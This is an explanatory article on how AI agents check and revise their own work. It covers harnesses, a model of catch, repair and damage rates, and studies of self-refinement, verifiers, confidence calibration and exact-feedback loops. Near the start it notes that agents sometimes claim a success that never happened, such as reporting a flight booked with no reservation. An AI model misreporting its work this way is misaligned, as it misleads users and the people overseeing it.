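# When AI agents can correct their own work: self-correction and external monitoring on tasks with and without a checkable answer

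## How an agent can find out that its work is wrong

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and seeing their results. A coding agent, for example, reads a program's files, edits one, runs the program, reads the error message and edits again. The model itself only produces text, so other software, called the harness, has to carry out its commands, return the results, keep its notes and end the run. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026), a harness must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools, and manage its context, the limited stretch of text the model can take in at once. It must also include at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

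That last condition matters because agents sometimes report a success that never happened. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives an example. An agent may end its run with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The reservation is ground truth, meaning a correct answer or outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the work.

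In many harnesses, the agent makes an attempt, a verifier checks it, and the agent revises, repeating this cycle until a rule ends the run. The verifier can be a program, a model or a person. A verifier that watches during the run and can send feedback or halt the agent is called a monitor. Developers hope these cycles will make the agent's work more reliable. That depends on which errors the verifier can detect and whether revision introduces errors into work that was already correct.

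### Four steps that can each fail alone

To correct a mistake, an agent must notice that something is wrong, locate the error and repair it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) treats these as separate abilities and tests each on its own. An agent working in a loop also needs to know when to stop.

An agent might write a program that computes when invoices fall due but gets the end of February wrong. If the agent tests it only on a date in March, it won't notice the error and will hand the program in. If a test on a February date fails, the agent knows there is an error, but it may rewrite the function that prints the date instead of the one that computes it. It may also find the right function but add a rule that every fourth year is a leap year, which is wrong for 2100. Or it may fix the program correctly, then keep tidying the code and break something else.

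The crudest stopping rule is a cap, such as a spending limit. Anthropic's documentation for its agent software recommends setting a spending limit by default, because an agent without one runs until the model itself decides it has finished, which can take a long time on a request like "improve this codebase". A cap doesn't check whether the work is right, so a better rule refers to the goal. According to VentureBeat's summary, Anthropic advises users to name a measurable end state, say how the agent should prove it got there, and list what must not change on the way. If this statement is stored outside the agent's running context, it serves as a goal reference that the harness can return to after the agent has lost track of the goal.

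Some loops stop when revision no longer changes the solution. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use a deterministic revision procedure, so once it returns a solution word for word, it will keep returning the same one. They note that further revision is then pointless, but that the solution may still be wrong.

### Where a check can come from

The simplest way to check an agent's work is to have the model that did it look again. This is called intrinsic self-correction if the model receives no new information from outside. Whatever led the model to write an error may also lead it to approve the error. Externally guided correction uses a signal that the model did not produce. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, lists code interpreters, proof assistants, search engines, stronger models and people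 among the sources of such signals. A later outcome can also provide a signal if it comes in time for the agent to use it.

Whether a signal contains new information matters more than who reads it. An agent that runs its own code and reads the crash report learns something from outside, even though it is the only judge of its work. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, presents this as a principle, using the example of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that writes an interface, opens it, takes a screenshot and compares the picture with the request. Meiklejohn argues that looking at the rendered page is a much stronger check than re-reading the code because the work now appears in a different form. An agent that misunderstood the request will still approve a picture of the wrong page, so Meiklejohn goes too far in adding that the same mistake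 cannot then happen twice.

Programs, models and human experts can all check an agent's work, but each has faults. Anthropic describes checks by program as fast, cheap and repeatable, but brittle, because they can reject a valid answer that does not match the expected pattern. Models handle free-form work better, but their verdicts vary from run to run, and developers have to calibrate them against human judgments. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. Whoever reviews the work, the agent can ignore the reviewer's comments unless the harness blocks the work until it passes.

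### From an exact check to disputed success

The task limits what any verifier can do. Some tasks have an exact check. A program can count the words in a summary, and proof software can confirm that every line of a formal proof follows from the lines before it. But these checks cover only the condition they test. A summary with the required word count may still misstate its subject, and a valid formal proof may prove a slightly different theorem from the one its author intended.

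Software tests run a program on only some of its possible inputs, so faulty code can pass. Correct code can also fail. Anthropic mentions a flaw found in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where a task may ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location.

No program can determine whether an essay is good or whether a reply to an angry customer has the right tone. That takes expert judgement or a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader applies item by item. Anthropic's rule of thumb for a good task is that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes. A lot of real work needs both kinds of check. For a refund request, a program can check the database to see whether the money went out, but a reader has to judge whether the message was kind.

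On other tasks, the outcome arrives too late to help an agent that has to finish the same day. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei gives the example of a new diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second but which would take years to test on a general population. The hardest tasks are those on which experts disagree about what success would be, since waiting does not resolve the disagreement. For example, specialists may differ over whether a research report is comprehensive, and a market scan and a scientific report call for different standards.

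The next eight cases cover, in order, models that re-check their answers without an outside signal, text and puzzles with an exact checker, coding agents, research mathematics, an application builder, graded writing and film ratings, long runs, and research where experts may disagree.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. But Wei also gives examples where this advantage shrinks or reverses. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay did. An answer key, or a set of tests that covers a program well, makes checking quick, although somebody has to prepare it first. Checking is also easier when an answer can be split into parts. Kamoi and colleagues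 mention the request to name some politicians born in New York, where each name can be checked separately.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why checking an answer can be easier than producing one. With facts, recognition is easier than recall, as when someone can't remember a name but recognises it on hearing it. With computation, the structure of the problem can make a solution easier to check than to find, as in sudoku. Whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve is the P versus NP question, which is still open. With matters of taste, a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it, but there is no objective measurement to show that the reader is right.

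How easily a checker can catch an error depends largely on how plausible the error looks. Davidson and colleagues point out that "The capital of France is Banana" is far easier to reject than "The capital of France is London". A model's own mistakes are mostly of the second, harder kind, because it wrote them on the basis that they looked likely.

Confirming a reported fault can also be easier than confirming that there are none. If a reviewer reports that a program crashes on an empty file, anyone can run it on an empty file to check. Showing that no file makes it crash requires reasoning about every possible input. The producer can sometimes make checking easier by supplying evidence with the work, such as citations or a formal proof. For example, multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from their product is extremely slow, so a checker who receives the primes along with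 the product has a much easier task than one who receives only the product.

### What one round of correction does to accuracy

Suppose a share p of an agent's first attempts are right. A check flags a share c of the wrong attempts (the catch rate) and a share f of the right ones (the false alarm rate). The agent revises only the flagged attempts. Revision corrects a share r of the flagged wrong attempts (the repair rate) and makes a share d of the flagged right ones wrong (the damage rate).

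Right work stays right unless the check flags it and revision then spoils it, which happens to a share f·d. Wrong work becomes right only if the check catches it and the repair succeeds, which happens to a share c·r. Weighting the two groups by their size gives the accuracy after one round:

p' = p(1 − f·d) + (1 − p)·c·r

*The Calibration Floor* (2026) expresses the same relation as a gain, (1 − p)·c·r − p·f·d. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines the four rates into two: the chance that a right answer survives revision and the chance that a wrong one becomes right. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) also uses two rates. Two are enough to predict the result, but all four are needed to tell which part of the process is at fault.

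Now let c, r and d be 0.5 and f be 0.1. The table follows 100 pieces of work through one round.

| Right at the start | Check | Errors repaired | Right work spoiled | Right after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | c = 0.5, f = 0.1 | 10 | 3 | 67 |
| 90 | c = 0.5, f = 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 88 |
| 90 | exact: c = 1, f = 0 | 5 | 0 | 95 |

The same check raises the weaker model's score by seven points but lowers the stronger model's by two, because the stronger model's output contains fewer errors to catch and more good work to disturb. The check flags 14 of the stronger model's 100 pieces, and nine of those were fine. An exact checker removes the problem even if the model gets no better at repair. Real models will differ in all four rates, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions about any particular system.

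The gain turns into a loss when p rises above c·r / (c·r + f·d), which is 83% here. For the model that starts at 90% to benefit, with the other rates unchanged, the false alarm rate would have to fall below about 5.6%, so a better agent needs a more precise check. A check's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will help. A verifier that approves everything is useless, yet it gives the correct verdict on 90 of the stronger model's 100 pieces, while the check in the example does so on only 86.

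What about further rounds? Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, work this out on the assumption that the rates stay the same from round to round. Write L for the break-even point c·r / (c·r + f·d) and a for 1 − f·d − c·r. After t rounds, accuracy is

L − aᵗ(L − p)

In the example, a is 0.7, so each round closes 30% of the remaining distance to 83%. Both models end up at 83% regardless of their starting accuracy, one rising to it and the other falling. If the check never causes correct work to be changed, the limit is 100%. That is surely too optimistic in practice, because errors that survive several repairs are likely to be the hard ones, and the repair rate should drop as they accumulate.

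### The comparison with a fresh attempt

A rise from 60% to 67% does not show that correction was worth doing, because the round used extra computation, which can raise accuracy without any correction. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) considers Self-Refine, a method in which a model answers, criticises its answer and rewrites it. Three rounds take seven calls to the model, while a plain answer takes one. The fair comparison is therefore with seven independent attempts, using the most common answer as the result. Drawing fresh attempts in this way is called resampling, and correction is worth doing only if it does better than resampling with the same amount of computation.

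In the example, correction looks less useful when compared with voting that uses the same number of calls. One round of answering, criticising and rewriting takes three calls, the same as a vote among three attempts. Suppose that the attempts are independent and, as the worst case for voting, that all wrong answers agree with each other. The weaker model then reaches about 65% by voting, slightly less than the 67% from correction, while the stronger model reaches about 97% by voting, against 88% from correction. Assuming independence favours voting, though, because a model that misreads a question once will often misread it again, and the majority answer will then be wrong.

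An agent with an exact checker doesn't need a vote, because it can keep generating attempts until one passes. The repair rate can then be compared with the share of failed tasks on which a fresh attempt would succeed. That share will usually be lower than the model's overall accuracy, since the tasks it has failed are harder than average. Bilal and colleagues treat the choice between revising and starting over as a question of how to allocate a budget. Their procedure revises a solution until revision stops changing it, then uses the remaining budget for new solutions. They also define net repair as the number of wrong answers that revision corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of revisions.

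Comparisons at equal compute also need to define compute. Mirzaei counts every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model generates, including criticism that never appears in the final answer. Bilal and colleagues also count the processing of text that the model reads, and they separately measure how many steps have to run one after another, which determines how long a user waits. Kamoi and colleagues warn that some experiments begin with a needlessly weak first prompt, which leaves easy errors for the correction to fix. They also warn that others use the correct answer to choose which attempts to revise, which guarantees a false alarm rate of zero.

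Resampling also has limits as a baseline. Voting works only when separate attempts can produce the same answer, so it does not work for essays. Choosing the best of seven essays still requires a verifier, which can miss errors and raise false alarms. On a long task, each new attempt means repeating the whole run, and an agent that has already sent an email cannot unsend it before trying again.

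## Models that re-check their answers with no outside signal

Researchers have mostly studied intrinsic self-correction on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where they can use an answer key, which the model never sees, to count the wrong answers it corrects and the correct answers it makes wrong.

### The first gains and what produced them

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) was one of two methods that made self-correction popular that year. In this method, a model criticizes and rewrites its own output for up to four rounds. The average gain across seven tasks was about 20 points. Much of it came from tasks where a judge picked the better of two outputs. GPT-4, for example, picked its own revised dialogue replies over its first drafts about three times in four. In mathematics the gain was at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything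 looks good" in 94% of cases, which left almost nothing to revise. The gain exceeded five points when an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong.

The second method, from Shinn, Berman and colleagues' *Reflexion* (2023), added a memory. After failing at a task, the agent writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-only simulator and solved 91% of the short Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. Both results depended on more than reflection, since the simulator reports when a task is complete and the coding agent could run tests it had written.

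Reflexion also gained 20 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each trial, a grader checked the agent's answers against the answer key, and the agent retried only the questions it had failed, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. The notes did seem to help, because agents that retried without them solved none of their failed questions. But in ordinary use, an agent isn't told which questions to retry.

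*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of such gains came from the answer key. The models answered a question, reviewed their answer for problems, and used the review to answer again, for at most two rounds. In one version, the researchers used the key to stop the process once the answer was correct. In the other, the model decided without the key whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school math word problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge).

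| Model and benchmark | First answer | Answer key decides when to stop | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. On a multiple-choice test, the key can raise scores a great deal by itself. GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options. From the same starting score, a model that guessed at random among the untried options each time it learned it was wrong would reach about 88% in two rounds.

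Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to the models' poor judgement of whether an answer is correct. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems, but its changes more often turned a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA are plausible, so asking a model to look for problems may be enough to push it towards one. The researchers also tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo and on Llama-2, an open model from Meta, and accuracy fell with all of them.

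Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains from self-correction came from unequal comparisons. In one task, Self-Refine asked a model to write a text containing 20 to 30 given words, and reported that coverage rose from 44% to 67%. The first prompt did not clearly say that all the words had to appear, while the feedback step checked for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered coverage to 75.1%. Debate between several copies of a model also did worse than a simpler method in an equal comparison. With nine responses per problem, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and a plain majority vote scored 88.2%.

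Kamoi and colleagues counted only experiments that started from a model's best possible answer, and found no reliable success from prompting alone on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to checking, such as those whose answers split into separate parts. Models could also correct their answers when they had reliable outside feedback, or after fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) with a large amount of data. The researchers see producing feedback as the bottleneck, since models can often use good feedback when they get it.

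### Training a model to revise

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models to correct their own answers. They first tested a model without this training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved 52.6% of the competition problems in a set called MATH. When told to look for a possible error and rewrite its solution if necessary, it solved 41.4%. It had corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of all the problems and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

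Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections hardly helped. The models mostly learned to keep their answers unchanged. One got better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting the new mistakes it made itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, had a related problem. A model can earn the same reward by giving its best answer first and repeating it, so it never has to learn to revise.

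Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, trains a model in two stages. The first rewards a right second answer while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model. This stops the model from improving both answers together and making no changes between them. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) for the second, where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. The bonus is α when the model corrects a wrong answer, −α when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

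After this training, the model solved 60.0% of the problems on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. It became somewhat better at repairing wrong answers, but the larger change was that it spoiled far fewer right ones. Before training, the second attempt repaired 9.7% of the wrong answers (c·r) and spoiled 30% of the right ones (f·d), which puts the break-even accuracy at 24%. After training, it repaired 14.5% and spoiled 2.3%, which puts break-even at about 86%.

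SCoRe also improved accuracy more than resampling did with the same budget of 32 solutions per problem. A majority vote among 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. The model gets no outside signal in use, but its training rewards depend on the correct answers, so the method needs problems that somebody can already grade. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of correction, and later rounds may help less.

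### Choosing among answers the model already has

Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff* tests whether models can recognize a right answer, separately from whether they can fix a wrong one. Each model wrote eight solutions to each of 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, and then chose one solution per problem. GPT-5.4-mini wrote at least one right solution on 54.7% of the problems and chose a right one on 41.9%. So on 11 of the 86 problems, it wrote a right solution but chose a wrong one.

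GPT-5.4-mini still chose better than chance. Jain reports that it recovered 36% of the possible improvement from sampling. If the possible improvement is the difference between an average single attempt and a perfect choice, a single attempt was right about 35% of the time and choosing added about seven points. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. Majority voting did not close the gap, because the sampled answers varied too much.

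Jain also had other models choose among the answers. Scores were 3.5 points higher than with self-selection when a stronger model from a different company chose, and 2.3 points lower when a weaker one did. With 86 problems, those are differences of only three and two problems. Jain also claims that the gap widens as models become more capable, but the evidence for this is also limited, since it comes from comparing two model families.

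In *SIEVE*, Kim tested six small open models on GSM8K and HumanEval under four conditions: no check, a plain self-check, a self-check in a separate verifier role, and a check by Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a much more capable model. The plain self-check did not raise any model's GSM8K score. Qwen3.5-4B, one of the smallest, lost 15.5 points, while the larger models' losses were too small to distinguish from chance. Gemma models' apparent gains on HumanEval were also within the range of chance.

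Gemini, the stronger checker, rejected between 0% and 14.4% of the right GSM8K answers, depending on which model had written the solutions. It also accepted as many as 89.5% of the wrong answers from a Gemma model. Gemini was a separate model from the small ones it checked, but it received no test result or other new information about the problem. A more capable checker may therefore help less than its ability suggests when it has only a plausible wrong solution to read.

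### An error that seems to come from someone else

Part of the difficulty may lie in how a harness presents a model's own work. Each message a chat model reads is labeled with its source, such as the user, a tool or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and told the model to audit the work. In other runs, they repeated the step word for word in a separate message labeled as coming from a user, a calculator or the system's stored memory.

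Models explicitly rejected the claim more often when it was labeled as coming from an outside source. The increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points and were statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 trials in each. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged false arithmetic in its own reasoning, but flagged it in 87% of trials when the same claim appeared as a stored memory. Earlier work had found that the word "Wait" could prompt a model to correct itself, but in these experiments it added nothing to the effect of a plain user message.

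Models flagged the false step more often, but their final answers did not become more accurate. They often reached the right value without mentioning the false step. The separate message changed the claim's label and also isolated the claim from a longer text, which showed the model where to look. Chen and colleagues tested this on one model by setting the claim apart with brackets and other unlabelled markers, and found that the separation and the label each contributed to the increase in flagging.

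A planted error like this one is also easier to reject than a capable model's own mistakes, which are more plausible. Giving a model its own draft as if someone else had written it takes little effort and may expose some errors, but it has not yet been shown to make the final answer correct more often.

### Why strong models gain least

To compare how well models of different strength correct their own errors, Li gave three older models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and asked each to re-check the answers it had got wrong. The last column of the table, calculated from Li's figures, shows the share of right answers a model could change to wrong ones before the losses cancelled out its corrections.

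| Model | Right at first | Wrong at first | Repaired | Repaired share of wrong answers | Spoiled share of right answers that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 470 | 30 | 5 | 17% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 352 | 148 | 43 | 29% | 12.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 332 | 168 | 45 | 27% | 13.6% |

Li calls the strongest model's lower repair rate the accuracy-correction paradox, and proposes that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. Most of GPT-3.5's mistakes were calculation errors, which are easy to fix on a second pass, while most of DeepSeek's came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it. The evidence is thin because the models classified their own errors and DeepSeek's repair rate is based on five repairs. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 6% to 35% and contains GPT-3.5's entire interval.

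By the accuracy formula, strong models can gain less and lose more from re-checking than weak ones, even if they repair errors just as well, because they have fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to spoil. DeepSeek's repairs would add one percentage point to its score, and GPT-3.5's would add nine. Li did not have the models re-check their right answers, so it is unknown how many they would have spoiled. Spoiling five of its 470 right answers would have erased DeepSeek's gain.

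Weaker models have more room to improve by re-checking their answers, but they can also lose more accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Llama-2 fell from 62% to 36.5% on GSM8K after two rounds, a much larger loss than GPT-4's. The largest loss Kim reported also came from one of the smaller models. A developer can't assume that self-checking will help a weak model just because it makes many errors.

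Li also found that a model's ability to recognise its errors did not always match its ability to repair them. When asked whether its solution was correct, Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, yet it repaired 29% of them when told to verify and correct its work. It must often have solved the problem afresh without noticing a mistake, which is close to resampling. More precise feedback did not always help. When Li had each model name the step where it had gone wrong and gave that back as a hint, the repair rates of the two weaker models fell by about half, while DeepSeek went from five repairs to eight. The hints were the models' own guesses, and a wrong guess may have kept the model working on the wrong part of its solution.

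### Do the favourable results conflict with these?

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, tests 11 correction methods on about 100 problems from each of seven datasets. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised scores by 22.1 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 8.2 on the algebra problems in AQUA, by 6.7 on MATH and by 5.3 on GSM8K. Other methods did worse, and Reflexion without its outside tools lowered the GSM8K score by 18.8 points.

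Some of these gains probably reflect weak starting points. The models began at 18.6% on GPQA, whose questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A score below guessing suggests the first prompt led the models to miss some questions for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. On GSM8K, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised the score by 5.5 points in one pass, slightly more than Self-Refine did.

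That explanation fails for MATH and AQUA, where asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered scores and Self-Refine raised them. Extra computation may account for part of the difference, since Tie and colleagues used single answers as their baselines rather than a vote among several. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite effect on MATH, where Self-Refine lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 52.8% to 51.8%. The two teams used different models and prompts, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the title of Huang and colleagues' paper, "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet", namely that self-correction by prompting is unreliable but does not always fail.

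Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, may be a stronger counterexample, but the evidence is mixed. They often try a step, find a contradiction and go back. In the role-labelling experiments, the reasoning model gpt-oss-20B flagged 76.7% of the errors planted in its own reasoning without any relabelling, while Llama-3.3-70B flagged none. Tie and colleagues found that correction methods added little to DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had trained it on the checking habits of a reasoning model. QwQ, a smaller reasoning model, improved on most of the benchmarks.

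The timing of the checking explains why these findings are consistent. A reasoning model does much of its checking before it answers, so its corrections count towards p, the share of initial answers that are correct. The remaining errors are ones that this checking missed, so the same model can catch fewer errors by checking again. An added self-check at the end can therefore be useless to a model that corrects itself well while thinking. As with SCoRe, training can teach this ability by rewarding correct answers to problems with known solutions.

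### Confidence that does not pick out the failures

An agent that could tell which of its answers were likely to be wrong would need to revise only those. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested for this ability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), using agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. After each task, they showed the agent the full record of its run and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The records contained outside information from the tools the agents had used, but nobody told the agents whether they had succeeded.

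An agent's confidence ratings can be judged on calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%, for example. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify which tasks it failed.

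Self-correction depends on how well an agent can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it flags both equally often, revision raises accuracy only if the ratio of the repair rate to the damage rate exceeds the initial ratio of right to wrong answers. An agent that starts at 90% accuracy would have to fix flagged wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils flagged right ones.

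Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used two benchmarks with checkable answers. GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers used 165 of them and compared each short answer with the correct one. Each question has a single correct answer, although they describe GAIA as open-ended, by which they mean that an agent can take many routes through the web. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and can change their bookings, and a program compares the final database with the expected one. The researchers kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors.

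Calibration improved markedly in recent models, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but from a low level. For most models, setting aside the tasks with the lowest confidence raised accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random. Some recent models did better, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists a discrimination of 0.72 for that model. On GAIA, discrimination was often higher than on τ-bench, but it did not improve noticeably over time and got worse in some of the newest models. The top-ranked agent on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA has a calibration score of 0.97 out of 1 and a discrimination of 0.80. Its average confidence is therefore almost exactly right, but when one task it solved is compared with one it failed, it is more confident about the failed task roughly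 one time in five.

Rabanser and colleagues also combined the quality of these ratings with two other measures: how consistently an agent behaves when it repeats a task, and how well it copes with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but this wider measure of reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that the benchmarks differ because τ-bench tasks are more structured. An airline agent has a small set of permitted actions, so a reworded request usually leads it to the same few steps. On the open web, slightly misreading a reworded question can start a different line of search, and every later step builds on the mistake.

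## Revising text, plans and puzzles against an exact checker

An exact checker flags every wrong attempt and no right ones, so accuracy after one round depends only on the starting accuracy and the repair rate. Experiments with exact checkers therefore measure how well models act on correct feedback, separately from how well they find errors.

### Nineteen models and a full list of violations

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models three kinds of writing task, with 480 cases of each. Exact-length tasks require a text of a set number of words, between 10 and 500, that contains a few given words or phrases. Lexical tasks require given words to appear, sometimes at a specified position or at the end of a specified sentence. Compositional tasks fix the number of sentences and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

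The model writes a draft and a program checks it. If the draft fails, the program lists every violation, for example that the text has 112 words instead of the target 100 and lacks a required phrase. The model reads this list together with its draft and the earlier dialogue, then writes a new draft. The loop ends when a draft meets every requirement or after eight revisions. The same rules produce the feedback and decide success, so wrong or incomplete feedback can't explain a failure.

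The table shows the percentage of cases that some of the models completed. The second column is a calculated upper limit for resampling.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, nine fresh drafts (at most) | Exact length, after revision | Lexical, after revision | Compositional, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 38 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 49 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
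| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 27 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 23 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 19 | 15.6 | 43.3 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

Average success across the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Newer and larger models did not always do better. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, averaged 75.8%, while the much newer Qwen3.7 Plus averaged 69.0%.

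The strongest models clearly used the feedback. A first draft and eight revisions make nine drafts, so the fair comparison is with writing nine fresh drafts and keeping any that passes. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 99.6% of the exact-length cases with revision. If fresh drafts pass as often as its first drafts did, nine of them would complete at most 38%, and the true figure would be lower because some cases stay hard on every attempt. Qwen3 14B completed 15.6% with revision, compared with a maximum of 19% for fresh drafts, so the feedback may not have helped it.

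Repair rates also changed from round to round, in ways that depended on the task. On exact-length tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 29% of its failed drafts in the first revision, 45% of the remainder in the second, 58% in the third and 75% in the fourth. A failed revision could still bring the word count closer to the target, making the next revision easier. On lexical tasks, Llama 3.1 8B's repair rate fell from 10% to 2% over the four rounds. The remaining cases were probably the hard ones, and a revision can't partly fix a word in the wrong position.

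To test whether strong revisers had simply started from better drafts, Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave pairs of models the same drafts on 240 exact-length cases. Starting from drafts by GLM-4 9B, another small open model, Llama 3.1 8B completed 85.4% of the cases and GLM completed 8.3%. Llama's lead over the three models it was paired with ranged from 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points. If a harness has several models available, passing a failed draft to a better reviser could therefore help far more than allowing extra rounds.

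### The word-count loop as a control system

Engineers call this kind of loop feedback control. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a target and turns the heating on or off. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) applies this idea to self-correction. The model corresponds to the heating system, the error detector to the thermometer and the correction prompt to the thermostat's signal. The paper also borrows the engineering terms overshoot, for a correction that spoils good content, and oscillation, for an answer that alternates between versions.

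The comparison works best for word counts, where an error has a size and a direction. Let d be the number of words in a draft minus the target, and let a be the change in the word count that the model makes. The next error is then the present error plus the change:

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + aₜ

If a draft has 120 words and the target is 100, d is +20 and the exact correction is a = −20. The next table shows three invented models starting from this draft, with changes rounded to whole words.

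| Invented model | Share of the requested change it makes | Start | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converges | 90% | +20 | +2 | 0 | done | done |
| Under-corrects | 25% | +20 | +15 | +11 | +8 | +6 |
| Overshoots | 200% | +20 | −20 | +20 | −20 | +20 |

The under-correcting model changes the length in the right direction every time but would still be a word or two over after eight revisions. The overshooting model cuts 40 words when it should cut 20, then adds 40 when it should add 20, and never gets closer.

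If a model always makes a share α of the requested change, an error of dₜ becomes (1 − α)dₜ in the next round. The error shrinks only if α is between 0 and 2, and the model reaches the target in one step if α is 1. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) gives the same range for feedback without delay but shows that delay narrows it sharply. A system that reacts to old measurements keeps correcting errors it has already fixed, so if each correction responds to the error from five rounds earlier, α has to stay below about 0.285.

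In real models, α varies. Jiang, Liu and colleagues asked models to lengthen or shorten a fixed text by between one and 50 words. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction in 90% of cases. Qwen3 8B did so in 47% and left the word count unchanged in half. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much when shortening and add too little when lengthening.

These measured responses only slightly improved predictions of what the models did over several rounds. Predictions fitted to each model were off by an average of 15.5 words, compared with 17.5 for a single curve for all of them. For six of the nine models, predicting no change at all was more accurate. A model's response to a signal also depends on the text and the dialogue so far, whereas a heating system responds to the same signal in much the same way each time.

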